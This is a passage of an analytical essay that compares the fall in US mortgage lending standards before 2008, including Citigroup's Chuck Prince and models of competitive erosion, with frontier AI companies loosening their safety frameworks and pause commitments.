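# Falling mortgage lending standards before 2008 as a comparison for the loosening of AI safety commitments

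## Mortgage lending, AI safety frameworks and the comparison between them

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, mortgage lenders in the United States relaxed their underwriting standards, the tests a lender applies before granting a loan, such as proof of income, a credit score, a down payment and a ceiling on debt relative to income. Borrowers later defaulted in record numbers, and the losses spread to banks and funds around the world that had bought securities backed by the loans. Since 2023, companies that build the most advanced AI systems have published safety standards for their own work, and some have already relaxed them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, concluded that the largest of them had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges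 even as capabilities grow* (2026). People in both industries have explained the loosening by saying that a firm that kept the old standard would have lost ground to rivals that had dropped it.

### One loan, from broker to investor

Suppose a family with a weak credit record wants to borrow $200,000 to buy a house in 2005. Such a loan is called a subprime mortgage and usually carries a higher interest rate than other mortgages. The family goes to a broker, who doesn't lend money but takes the application, gathers the paperwork and looks for a willing lender. The family, the lender or both pay the broker on the day the loan closes. At the time, lenders often paid brokers more for loans with higher rates.

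The originator is the firm that makes the loan, whether or not it keeps it. Here it could easily be an independent mortgage company, which takes no deposits. *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, found that such companies made about half of all higher-priced mortgages, most of them subprime, between 2004 and 2006. A mortgage company borrows money from a bank, lends it to the family, sells the loan and uses the proceeds to make another. It earns fees at closing and, some weeks or months later, whatever the loan's buyer pays above the loan amount. Its income depends much more on how many loans it can make and sell than on how they perform, although the sale contract usually required the originator to buy back a loan if the borrower missed the first few payments.

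The buyer is a Wall Street bank that securitizes loans, which means it pools them and sells investors securities paid from the borrowers' payments. The bank transfers a few thousand loans to a trust, and the trust issues bonds in several classes. Each month the senior class is paid first and the junior classes share what remains. The junior classes also bear losses first. In a $500 million pool with $100 million of junior bonds, if borrowers default on 10 percent of the money and the sale of their houses recovers half of that, the junior bondholders absorb the entire $25 million loss. If borrowers default on 40 percent and the sales recover only 40 percent of that, the loss is $120 million, so the junior bonds become worthless and the senior bondholders lose $20 million.

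Rating agencies, which grade bonds for risk, gave most of a typical subprime pool their top grade, AAA, because they judged the second outcome very unlikely. The sellers of the bonds paid the agencies for these grades. The bank also had its profit once the bonds were sold, usually within months of the family's closing. But the investors collected their return over years, from what the family and thousands of others managed to pay.

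In its *Report to Congress on the Root Causes of the Foreclosure Crisis* (2010), HUD, the federal housing department, named the high profits at each stage, from making the loans to issuing the bonds, as one driver of the surge in subprime lending. It also thought the way credit rating agencies earned their fees had probably contributed to their excessive optimism.

### The lending standards that fell

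According to HUD, underwriting began to deteriorate around 2003. Lenders accepted the income borrowers wrote on the form, without pay slips or tax returns. This was common in "alt-A" loans, which went mostly to people with good credit scores whose applications were risky in some other way. Down payments also shrank. A lender that had once required a down payment of 10% or 20% might now finance nearly the whole price, so a small fall in the house's value would leave the owner owing more than it was worth.

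Lenders also stopped checking whether borrowers could afford the loan for its full term. A common subprime product was the 2/28 mortgage, with a fixed rate for two years and an adjustable rate for the remaining 28. If the family's rate starts at 7.5 percent, the monthly payment is about $1,400. If the rate rises to 10.5 percent after two years, the payment rises to about $1,810. A lender that checked the family's income against only the first payment would approve people who could never afford the second. Rising house prices mostly hid this problem, because a family in trouble could sell at a profit or refinance. HUD calls rising prices the "primary safety valve" for unaffordable mortgages, and borrowers lost it when price growth slowed in late 2006.

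Subprime lending grew from $37 billion in 1990, or 9 percent of all mortgage lending by value, to $625 billion in 2005, or roughly a quarter, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. That growth is not in itself a fall in standards, since a lender can knowingly accept a weaker borrower and charge more. The spread of interest-only loans, on which the borrower at first repays none of the principal, is closer to a fall in standards. Their share rose from 2 percent in 2004 to 20 percent in 2007. HUD also relied on studies that found that the credit quality of new loans was weakening and that lenders were refusing a smaller share of applications. By mid-2008, the share of mortgages in serious arrears or entering foreclosure was more than double the previous record in a survey that went back to the late 1970s.

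### Safety frameworks and pause commitments

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. People can use the same skill in a model for good or harm. For example, a model that helps engineers find and repair software flaws can also help thieves find flaws to exploit.

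A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities it considers dangerous and what safeguards it will apply if its models develop them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more did so later. By December 2025, twelve companies in all had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

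Before releasing a new model, and often during its training, the developer usually tests it for dangerous abilities. The testers try to draw out everything the model can do, because a weaker effort would understate the danger. They compare the results with thresholds the company has written down in advance. In the version of Anthropic's framework that METR examined, one threshold was the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use weapons of mass destruction. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them has the model. Others limit what users can get from the model. OpenAI's framework had two levels. A "High" capability required safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one required them while the model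 was still in development.

A pause commitment is a company's promise that, if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards exist, it will stop developing or releasing the model until they are ready. Nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development. Meta, for example, promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. By making such a promise, a company decides how to respond to a bad test result before anyone knows how much money the model would earn. The promise also gives the company a reason to start on the safeguards early, because finishing them late would delay the product. It resembles a lender's rule that an applicant without proof of income gets no loan.

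The companies wrote these rules for themselves, however, and all twelve frameworks had provisions for changing them. California's Senate Bill 53 has since required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that such laws add consequences for violations but let the companies decide what their frameworks contain and check their own compliance.

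### The comparison as an argument

Some terms make the comparison easier to state. Loosening is a change that lets a firm do what its earlier standard ruled out, whatever the reason for the change. Matching is loosening because a rival has loosened, or is expected to. An abstainer is a firm that keeps its standard after its rivals have lowered theirs. Competitive erosion is a fall in standards across an industry that comes about through matching. The argument then runs:

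1. When rivals loosen a standard, an abstainer loses customers, revenue or investors to them.
2. The harm from loosening comes later than the gain, and it falls largely on people outside the firm.
3. Regulators do not hold the standard in place.
4. So firms match one another and the standard falls across the industry, although each firm might prefer that it did not.

Lenders and AI companies both have a motive to loosen their standards, because those that keep strict ones can lose business to competitors. Chuck Prince, then head of Citigroup, gave the best-known expression of this in banking when he said in 2007 that his bank had to keep dancing while the music played. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes an AI company that spends more on safety, releases its models later, loses customers and risks losing the investors who pay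 for its computing power. The two federal programmes that insure or guarantee home loans are a roughly similar case in mortgage lending. Their share of lending fell from nearly 20 percent in 1994 to about 3 percent in 2006, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff noted that their loans had become less attractive as subprime lenders offered to finance more of a home's price. A private lender might not survive such a loss, though a government programme can.

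Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in September 2026 that market forces and competition will push AI companies to make their models safe, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026). This is plausible where customers can recognise a safer model and would suffer from an unsafe one. It is much less plausible where someone builds a weapon with a model's help, because the victims may never have been customers of any AI company.

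The second premise concerns deferred losses, meaning harm that appears only after the firm has collected the gain. The family's broker received the fee two years before the payment jumped. An AI developer likewise earns revenue from the day of release, while a serious misuse of the model may come much later, or never. Thomas adds that a catastrophe could bankrupt the responsible company, which therefore has little reason to fear the size of the lawsuits that would follow. The premise includes the word "largely" because some lenders and banks had kept bonds or had to take loans back, and failed as a result.

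Regulators could still have stopped the fall in standards, so the comparison has a third premise, regulatory retreat. This happens when a public authority withdraws, does not use or blocks rules that would have held a standard up. HUD found that before 2008, two federal agencies prevented state lending laws from applying to the institutions they supervised. *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* (Paech, 2026) reports that the European Union has postponed its toughest obligations on high-risk AI systems, some of them until 2028, and that the US federal government has moved towards overriding state AI laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attributes such retreats to rivalry between countries, each of which drops safeguards for fear that another will dominate AI. If that is correct, governments are matching one another's loosening much as firms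 do.

The last clause of the conclusion, about what firms would prefer, matters because companies that simply wanted lower standards would not join an agreement to keep them up. There is some sign of this preference in AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke in January 2025 of "a really bad equilibrium" in which even a responsible developer must speed up because others can cut corners (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, said that AI development needs to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observed that any of the leading developers could in theory slow down at any time, and listed competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. A company risks little by publicly supporting a joint slowdown that nobody is able to arrange, so these statements are weak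 evidence of what the companies would actually accept.

AI safeguards can erode gradually. GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* distinguishes sudden erosion, in which one defector prompts many companies to lower their safeguards at once, from gradual erosion, in which small increases in risk go unnoticed and add up.

A fall in standards across an industry, fast or slow, does not prove that firms were matching each other. Lenders may all have loosened their standards because house prices were rising and investors were eager for the bonds, which is a large part of HUD's explanation. AI developers may have independently found that their early thresholds were badly drawn. Showing that firms matched each other requires evidence that they loosened their standards because their rivals did. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on Anthropic's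 2026 revision of its framework, earlier versions had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

### Other comparisons of AI with 2008

The more common comparison with 2008 concerns AI investment. AI companies and their suppliers are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and many people fear that a collapse in this investment would spread through the financial system as the housing collapse did. In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) says he thinks this is unlikely. Many people worried about house prices in 2006, he writes, but hardly anyone worried about the AAA mortgage securities that firms were using as collateral for overnight loans. Today's lenders are nervous and charge high interest. Bonds of CoreWeave, which borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out, yield about 15 percent. Furman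 does see the risk growing. The five biggest spenders on AI put about half of the cash their businesses generated into capital spending in 2024, and 95 percent over the latest four quarters. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* compares the grades that agencies once gave to subprime bonds with the credit ratings that bankers are now seeking for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Neither comparison depends on the other. A developer with no debts could abandon a pause commitment to keep up with a rival, and keeping every safety promise would not rule out bankruptcy. The one connection is that a company in constant need of new money for computing can less easily afford to delay a model.

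Several writers have compared AI governance with finance before 2008. Paech, a scholar of financial law, argues that regulators of AI and digital platforms face problems familiar from financial regulation, namely opaque risks, fast-changing products and firms that know far more than their supervisors. He thinks digital regulators have a harder task in one respect, because they lack a common aim, whereas financial supervisors could agree on stability after 2008. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, calls the two situations "structurally analogous" because AI oversight examines one model at a time and can miss dangers that build up across companies, such as a trick that defeats several developers' safeguards. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that private bodies certifying AI developers would have the same conflict of interest as the rating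 agencies if the developers chose and paid them.

Two other comparisons concern the conduct of the firms themselves. *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario* (2024), an opinion article in West Hawaii Today, likens the rush to release new models to the risk-taking before 2008 that the public had to pay for, which is close to the second premise. Thomas comes closest to the argument as a whole, in which firms compete, a firm that abstains loses out, and there is no regulator. But he draws on the supervision of stockbrokers and does not mention mortgages.

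## What Chuck Prince said and what it was about

Chuck Prince ran Citigroup, then the largest bank in the United States, from October 2003 to November 2007. He was talking about loans for corporate takeovers when he said the bank was "still dancing", though the remark has come to stand for reckless mortgage lending. He later gave a quite different explanation for the bank's mortgage losses.

### The interview of July 2007

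Prince spoke to the Financial Times in Japan on 9 July 2007. The resulting article opened with him dismissing fears for the "cheap credit-fuelled buy-out boom". *The Musical Chairs Theory of Markets (Chuck Prince Edition)* (2007), a Naked Capitalism blog post from that week, reproduced much of the article.

In a buyout, a private-equity firm buys a company mostly with borrowed money, which the company then has to repay. Banks provide much of that money as leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already carry heavy debt. A firm paying $1 billion for a manufacturer might put in $300 million itself and have a bank such as Citigroup arrange a loan for the other $700 million. The bank collects a fee and sells most of the loan to other banks and to investment funds. Wall Street securitized many of these loans, as it did with mortgages.

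Standards had fallen in this market too. According to the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, leveraged loans at the height of the boom often lacked the usual covenants, which limit a borrower's other debts and require it to keep some cash. Some loans let a company pay interest by taking on more debt. Yves Smith, who wrote the blog post, had heard from friends in private equity that such terms made buyers careless about checking the companies they bought, because the bank could not force a restructuring if a deal went wrong.

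Prince expected the boom to end. "When the music stops, in terms of liquidity, things will be complicated," he said, meaning when investors would no longer readily put up money. Until then, he added, "you've got to get up and dance". Subprime mortgages came up in the interview as a problem too small to disturb the buyout market. Prince took some comfort from seeing banks and hedge funds buy troubled subprime lenders. He saw this as an example of investors quickly putting money into anything that looked like a bargain.

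The boom in buyout lending ended within weeks of Prince's remark. On 20 July, *Citi May Be Stuck With Bridge Loans* (Calculated Risk, 2007) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that Citigroup had been unable to sell the debt from four buyouts in the second quarter and was holding the loans itself. By 25 July, according to Breakingviews (2007), the bank was stalling on a £2.4 billion loan that the private-equity firm Terra Firma needed to buy the music company EMI. On 2 August, *Buy-out deals may be on hold for months* (Thal Larsen, 2007) reported that analysts put the loans large banks had promised for unfinished buyouts at $300 billion.

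### The remark as evidence about mortgages

Later writers applied the remark to mortgages or to finance in general. A column in The Independent treated it as the essence of the credit crisis and dated it to just before the mortgage market collapsed. Mother Jones' *Citi's Fallen Gurus Repent* took it as a comparison of global financial markets to musical chairs.

Prince rejected this reading when staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission questioned him on 17 March 2010. In the commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), he said he had been referring to private-equity lending and that the remark "had nothing to do with the mortgage business". He said much the same under oath at a public hearing on 8 April, according to RealClearMarkets' *Commissioners Blast 2 Former Top Executives at Citigroup* (2010). He had a motive to say so, because Citigroup had lost about $50 billion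 on subprime securities and the Treasury had put $45 billion into the bank to save it. But the 2007 article supports him. It was about buyouts from its first sentence and appeared months before Citigroup announced its big mortgage losses.

So the remark is not evidence that mortgage lenders lowered their standards to keep up with one another. Prince said, according to HuffPost, that neither his chief risk officer nor any senior banker or trader had seen "any material risk of loss" in the bank's top-rated mortgage securities until October 2007. Someone who sees no danger in an investment doesn't need pressure from rivals to make it. His claim is open to doubt, since the commission's final report describes repeated warnings to Citigroup executives from Richard Bowen, who supervised quality checks on the mortgages that the bank bought from other lenders. But even if the claim was false, that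 would not show that the bank took the risk because of competition.

Prince's testimony is still useful, but as evidence from a related market. The commission used his phrase as a heading for its pages on leveraged loans and commercial property, where standards also loosened but the damage was smaller. Prince said he knew that the terms in leveraged lending were bad for the banks, that competition had produced them, and that no single bank could refuse them. He was describing banks matching their competitors' terms, and he had taken part in it. His account makes it somewhat more plausible that mortgage lenders did the same, but it isn't an example of them doing so.

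A column in Time, published the same day as the interview, suggested that a bank that suspects a bubble cannot know when it will burst, and would be crazy to give up fees for the year or two or three before it does. This motive has less to do with rivals, since a bank with no competitors could reason the same way. Citigroup was probably motivated by both fees and competition. The fees explain why it wanted to arrange so many loans, but a lender without rivals would have had little reason to give up its covenants.

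### The defence at the hearing

Prince testified publicly on the second day of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Subprime Lending and Securitization and Government-Sponsored Enterprises (GSEs)* (2010), a three-day hearing in Washington. Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010) quoted the Wall Street Journal's account of his testimony. Prince said that Citigroup could have lost market share or key employees if it had avoided the bets its competitors were making. He said it would have been "impossible" to tell bankers that "we're not going to participate" and still have any people left.

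His point about employees is the stronger one. A bank that lends less this year can lend more next year, unless the people who know the clients have left for a rival, so even a short withdrawal could do lasting damage. Citigroup could also have lost other business by refusing to lend. Smith attributed its lead in mergers and acquisitions to its ability to fund them, and a private-equity firm that had to borrow elsewhere might well have moved its advisory work too.

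Bill Thomas, a Republican former congressman and the commission's vice chairman, compared Prince to a lemming and told him that he wasn't going to be "the lemming that stopped". The comparison answers only part of Prince's argument. Thomas was right that following the crowd offers no safety if the crowd is heading for disaster, but a lemming loses nothing by stopping, and Prince's argument was that a bank that stopped would lose a great deal. However, the losses that brought Citigroup to the edge of collapse came from mortgage securities, where Prince did not claim to have been following anyone.

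### The request to regulators

Prince also told the hearing that he had asked regulators to curb this kind of risk-taking across the industry. The 2010 post was sceptical of this claim and called for evidence.

Henry Paulson, who was Treasury secretary in 2007, had already described such a request in his memoir *On the Brink*, and the commission's investigator read the passage to Prince at the March interview. Paulson wrote that Prince asked at a dinner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on 26 June 2007, about two weeks before the Financial Times interview, whether regulators might "tamp down some of the riskier practices", given the competitive pressures. Paulson summed up the question as a plea to "order us not to take all these risks".

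Prince confirmed this account, although he was unsure of the date. Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, had organised the dinner, and the heads of almost all the big banks and securities firms were there. Prince recalled saying that competition had made the terms of buyout loans quite unfavourable for lenders and that no bank could back away alone. The banks could not agree among themselves to back away either. Prince told the investigator that if he had phoned his counterparts to propose it, his lawyers would have warned him that he could go to jail. He therefore thought the regulators should consider directing all the banks to tighten their terms.

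Paulson had no obvious reason to help Prince, so his account is good evidence that Prince made the request. But neither man described more than a question at a dinner, and it came late, after the loosest loans had already been made. By Prince's own account it concerned leveraged lending, so he was not asking anyone to restrain mortgage lenders. Bankers also did not always welcome a common rule. When federal agencies drafted guidance telling mortgage lenders to consider whether borrowers could still pay after their rates adjusted, the American Bankers Association objected that the guidance overstated the risk.

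### Pressure and choice

Prince's defence depends on the claims that withdrawing from buyout lending would have cost Citigroup business, that no bank could have borne the loss, and that only a rule for all banks could have helped.

Even his critics accepted that those who withdrew would suffer for it. Smith wrote in 2007 that anyone who pulls back early "looks like a moron" and drops down the industry rankings. The 2010 post applied the same reasoning to British mortgages. As lenders such as Bradford & Bingley offered ever larger multiples of a borrower's income, eventually as much as six times, a cautious competitor would lose its customers to them, and its chief executive would have to follow or lose the job. According to the post, this happens only if the rewards for taking risks last long enough, because a prudent bank can sit out a six-month boom much more easily than a four-year one.

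There is much less evidence that Citigroup could not have borne the cost of withdrawing. Prince called withdrawal impossible in both the interview and the hearing, but neither account of his testimony includes an estimate of the cost. Citigroup had $2.2 trillion in assets, a large consumer business and operations around the world. In July 2007 it had just reported the best six months in its 200-year history. It could surely have survived a few poor years in buyout lending, though Prince might have lost his job as chief executive.

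Some firms did withdraw from risky markets. *The Madness*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, gives the example of PIMCO, a large investment manager that stopped taking on new collateralized debt obligations (securities made by pooling other bonds), partly because the quality of mortgage securities had deteriorated. PIMCO had plenty of other business, so it could give this up more easily than a specialist could, but the same was true of Citigroup. Citigroup's stalling over EMI is weaker evidence that it was free to refuse, because by late July investors were turning down buyout debt and a cautious bank had less business to lose.

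Citigroup could also have lent less without leaving the market or waiting for a rule. Suppose a bank commits to $10 billion of buyout loans for a 2 percent fee, or $200 million. If the market turns before it sells the loans and they fetch only 90 cents on the dollar, it loses $1 billion. By committing half as much, it would give up $100 million in fees and avoid $500 million of that loss, and its bankers would still have deals to work on. On these figures, the full commitment is profitable on average if the chance of a turn is below 20 percent. A banker who thinks the chance is much lower will want to make the loans whatever rivals do, and Prince told the Financial Times that he didn't think the turning point had come.

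A bank could also have hedged by paying someone else to bear part of the loss if loan prices fell. Citigroup already sold the risk to investors as a normal practice, but the four unsold deals show the weakness of relying on this, because a bank can't sell its loans once investors stop buying.

These measures would have reduced Citigroup's own losses but would not have brought back the covenants. A bank that insisted on covenants when its rivals did not would often have lost the loan to one of them, so Prince had a good case for a common rule on covenants. AI executives who call for common limits can make a similar case, and like Prince, they can choose how much risk their own companies take until those limits exist.

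Competition also does not explain why Citigroup measured its risks so badly. At the hearing, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission quoted minutes of a 2007 meeting of senior bank supervisors, who concluded that the bank's management "did not fully appreciate" the market risk of the leveraged loans in its pipeline. They also found that its stress tests, which estimate losses under bad conditions, were insufficient. Better stress tests would probably not have driven bankers to leave for a rival. If the managers underestimated the danger, they were under less pressure to act against their own judgement than Prince's defence implies.

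The commission also quoted a 2007 memo from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Its author worried that committees too close to these products would grow used to them and miss small changes over a long period, much as happened with real estate in the 1980s. The author called this the "Boiling Frog Theory". A bank's standards could slip this way even if nobody there was watching its rivals.

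## How competition can lower a standard that every firm would rather keep

Competitive erosion requires matching, in which a firm loosens its standard because a rival has loosened or is expected to. Whether a firm was matching depends on whether it would have kept its standard if it had known that its rivals would keep theirs for as long as it did.

Suppose every mortgage lender in a city asks borrowers for pay slips. One lender drops the requirement, brokers start taking their clients there, and within a year the other lenders have dropped it too. This is competitive erosion if the others would have kept the requirement had the first lender kept it. It is not competitive erosion if they already thought pay slips were a waste of time and were about to drop them, even though an outsider would have seen the same changes on the same dates.

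The test includes the words "for as long as it did" because a lender whose rivals had to keep the old standard might well drop its own to take their customers. The same lender could still prefer a market where every lender asks for pay slips to one where none does, and it would then accept a rule that bound them all. The definition doesn't require the old standard to have been a good one. Lenders could each drop a useless requirement to match their rivals, and their borrowers would be better off.

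### Other reasons for standards to fall together

Lenders may loosen their standards together because they are all optimistic. Rajan and Ramcharan (2011) thought that the widespread belief in ever-rising house prices may have made it easier for banks to justify a large expansion of mortgage lending. A lender with that belief would relax its standards even in a town where it had no competitors. If competition is lowering standards, they should fall further where competition is stronger. A firm's own forecasts can also help distinguish the two explanations, since a lender whose analysts expected heavy losses did not loosen out of optimism.

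Rajan and Ramcharan made a comparison of this kind for the boom in US farmland in the early twentieth century. Land prices strayed furthest from the value of local crops in counties with many banks. Banks might simply have opened where the land had some other advantage, but they could not lend across state lines at the time, which allowed a better test. Neighbouring counties tend to have similar land whether or not a state line runs between them. If the number of banks merely reflected good land, the number in a neighbouring county should have been linked to high prices equally strongly in both cases. The link was stronger when the neighbouring county was in the same state. This is good evidence that the supply of credit raised prices, over and above anything people believed about the land. It is only indirect evidence that banks matched their rivals' lending standards, because it concerns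 the number of banks and the price of land, not why any bank lent as it did.

*Foreseen Risks* attributes riskier lending to changes in the economy and in the bank's franchise value, which is roughly the future profits it would lose by failing. This explanation does not depend on competition from rivals or excessive optimism. If it is right, a bank's standards should follow its own prospects, and a rival's change of policy should make little difference once those prospects are taken into account.

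Outside pressure, such as a government policy that rewards lending to poorer households, could also lower standards across the industry. But such a policy usually covers only some firms, and if the others loosen just as much, or loosen first, the policy cannot be the whole cause. In *Competition and Crisis in Mortgage Securitization*, Simkovic (2013) cites lenders' lobbying against safe-lending rules as evidence that the government did not push them into loose lending. The same lobbying also counts against the claim that lenders would rather have kept their standards, because firms that wanted to keep them should have welcomed a rule that bound everyone.

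Honest revision is the hardest of these to tell from matching. A firm may conclude that its standard was too strict, and sometimes it will be right. *A Dynamic Theory of Lending Standards* describes a market in which strict screening worsens the pool of people still looking for a loan, which gives banks more reason to stay strict. Standards can end up inefficiently tight, and loosening them would then be an improvement. A firm that revises honestly should have evidence from before the change, such as good repayment by borrowers who only just met the old standard. It should also be willing to tighten other rules when the evidence supports doing so. A change made just after a rival's suggests matching but does not prove it, because the firm may have learned from the rival's results.

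In *Bank Credit Cycles*, Gorton and He (2005) test whether banks react to their rivals or only learn from experience. If they only learn from experience, their past results should predict how they lend next, whereas if they react to one another, the difference between their results and their rivals' should predict it. In US credit card lending, this difference did help predict how banks lent. A similar test would be difficult for AI because it needs a lot of data, and a developer may have revised its safety framework only a few times.

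### The matching condition

A firm whose rivals have loosened can compare the profit it would lose by abstaining with the part of the added losses that it would bear by following them. It loosens when

m × ΔS > d × s × Δp × L

On the left, m is the profit margin and ΔS is the business the firm would lose by abstaining. On the right, L is the size of the possible loss, Δp is how much the firm's own loosening raises the probability of that loss, and s is the share of the loss that the firm bears. The last term, d, is a discount for delay, below 1 because a loss some years away weighs less than one today.

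In an invented example, a lender makes $100 billion of loans a year at a margin of 1 percent. If it abstains from matching its rivals' looser standards, it loses half of this business, which costs it $500 million. Matching them adds a 30 percent chance of a $4 billion loss, to which the lender applies a discount factor of 0.8. If it has sold most of the risk and bears only a tenth of the loss, the expected cost of matching is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 × $4 billion, or $96 million, so it matches. If it bears the whole loss, the expected cost is $960 million, so it abstains. The lender switches from matching to abstaining when its share of the loss reaches about 52 percent.

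A lender that bears one tenth of the loss would match its rivals however great the danger, because even a certain loss would cost it $320 million, less than the $500 million it would give up by abstaining. It would abstain only if it stood to lose less than $9.6 billion of its loans by doing so. A lender that bears the whole loss does respond to the danger, but its decision depends on its own estimate. If it puts the added probability at 5 percent instead of 30, its expected cost falls to $160 million and it matches. Optimism and competition can therefore act together. This lender faced the choice only because its rivals had loosened their standards, and it would have chosen differently with a better forecast.

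The condition covers only one year's business. If abstaining also drives away staff who won't return, as Prince feared, the left side should include profits lost in later years. Δp excludes any danger that rivals create by themselves, which the firm cannot avoid by abstaining. Nobody has good figures for Δp or L for an AI developer, but some arguments about AI are easy to match to a term in the condition. For example, Thomas's point that a catastrophe could bankrupt the company responsible is a reason to think that s is small.

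### Managers who hide losses

A firm can also be under pressure from rivals without losing any customers to them. In the model that Rajan (1994), in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, proposed, the pressure comes through the people who judge a bank's managers. The managers have short horizons and care about their reputations. *Portfolio and Financing Adjustments for US Banks* (2017) identifies two key assumptions. A bank can convincingly manipulate its earnings for a short time, and investors put more weight on a manager's ability in normal times than in a recession, when they expect every manager to do badly. The model then works as follows:

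1. A bank discovers that some of its loans are bad. It can call them in and report a loss, or renew them, which hides the loss for a while and makes it larger.
2. Investors can't see the loans, so they judge the manager by the bank's earnings.
3. While other banks report profits, a loss looks like poor judgement, so the manager renews the bad loans. The manager also keeps making new ones, because stopping would suggest that the bank had run out of good borrowers.
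4. The bank's healthy earnings make it harder for the next bank to admit a loss.
5. When the economy turns, losses are common and one more reveals little about a manager. The banks then cut back together and blame the economy.

Suppose that calling in its bad loans would cost a bank $100 million today, while renewing them would cost it $150 million later. Renewing wastes $50 million, so the manager will do it only if the boost to the bank's reputation from reporting good earnings is worth more than that. The boost might be worth $80 million when nearly every rival is reporting a profit, but only $20 million when half of them are reporting losses.

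In *Curbing the Credit Cycle*, Aikman, Haldane and Nelson (2010), working at the Bank of England, rebuilt the model and worked out when a bank's choice depends on other banks. In very good times a bank takes risks even if no other bank does, and in bad times it is cautious even if all the others take risks. In between, it does what it expects the others to do. Only this last effect is matching, and they named it after Keynes, who had written that a "sound" banker is one who is ruined in a conventional way along with his fellows. They named the effect of good times after Prince, whose 2007 remark they date to 2006.

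In Rajan's model, a bank can also loosen its standards in a way outsiders may not notice, by keeping its written rules but no longer enforcing them on existing borrowers. AI developers depend on investors too, and a developer that delays a model for safety work while its rivals release theirs could appear to have fallen behind. The parallel isn't exact, because the bank's manager is hiding a failure, while the developer could explain the delay, though investors might not believe the explanation.

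The evidence for the model is mixed. If weak banks imitate strong ones in good times, banks' results should be close together in a boom and spread out in a bust. VoxEU's *Curbing the credit cycle* reports that the share returns of major UK banks were closer together in 2006 and 2007 than ever before, then spread out sharply in 2008. But banks that had bought similar assets for any other reason would show much the same pattern. The model also implies that heavy lending leads to heavier losses later, but Gorton and He cite earlier research that found no such pattern in US bank lending between 1950 and 1992.

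### Lenders who stop screening

*Lending Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) presents a model in which banks loosen their standards because the mix of applicants changes. Each bank has private information about its own borrowers. When a stranger applies, the bank can't tell whether the applicant is new to every lender or has been rejected as a bad risk by another bank. It screens applicants mainly to keep out those whom other banks have rejected.

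Suppose a bank has 100 applicants it doesn't know. Other banks have rejected 40 of them, all bad risks, and the other 60 are new to every lender, 6 of them bad risks. If the bank lent to all 100, 46 percent of the loans would go bad. Then a boom brings in more first-time borrowers of the same quality, so the bank has 360 newcomers, 36 of them bad risks, and the same 40 rejects. The share of bad risks falls to 19 percent. If screening costs $2,000 per applicant and a bad loan costs $8,000, screening used to save the bank an average of $3,680 per applicant and now saves only $1,520, which is less than it costs. These figures are also invented, but they show that a bank can have good reason to stop screening even when no applicant has become safer and nobody is being optimistic.

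Competition makes it harder for banks to keep screening, because banks that lend to everyone win the new borrowers. *Bank Competition and Credit Booms* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2015) describes the banks in this model as giving up borrower quality for market share. But a bank that loosens its standards while its rivals stay strict ends up with the borrowers they reject, which discourages it from loosening alone. An AI developer with lax safeguards might similarly attract users whom other companies' models had refused. It would collect their subscriptions, though, and other people would suffer most of the harm, so this deterrent is probably weaker in AI.

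Dell'Ariccia and Marquez found that the lower standards leave banks with worse loans and lower profits but expand total credit, and that borrowers gain more than banks lose. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009), which tested theories of this kind on subprime applications, points out that the result can still be bad for society, because weaker loans make a financial crisis more likely. So banks may wish they had all kept a standard that their customers are glad to see dropped. The case for restoring it then depends on the harm to everyone else. The same could be true of a pause commitment in AI, since customers generally benefit from getting a better model sooner.

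The model is a mixed case under the definition. An influx of new borrowers starts the process, much as an outside push would, and could by itself lead a bank to stop screening. The decline in screening counts as competitive erosion only to the extent that banks would have kept screening if their rivals had.

### The prisoner's dilemma and repeated play

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of how firms can end up with an outcome none of them wants. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker later added the story of two suspects facing prison. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if both confess than if both stay silent.

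The invented lender can be put in the same position by giving it one rival of equal size. Suppose that the loans an abstainer loses all go to the other lender, and that each lender bears a tenth of its losses. A lender that loosens alone has half as much business again, so its expected cost rises from $96 million to $144 million. Its expected yearly profit, in millions of dollars, is then:

| | Rival keeps its standard | Rival loosens |
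|---|---|---|
| Lender keeps its standard | 1,000 | 500 |
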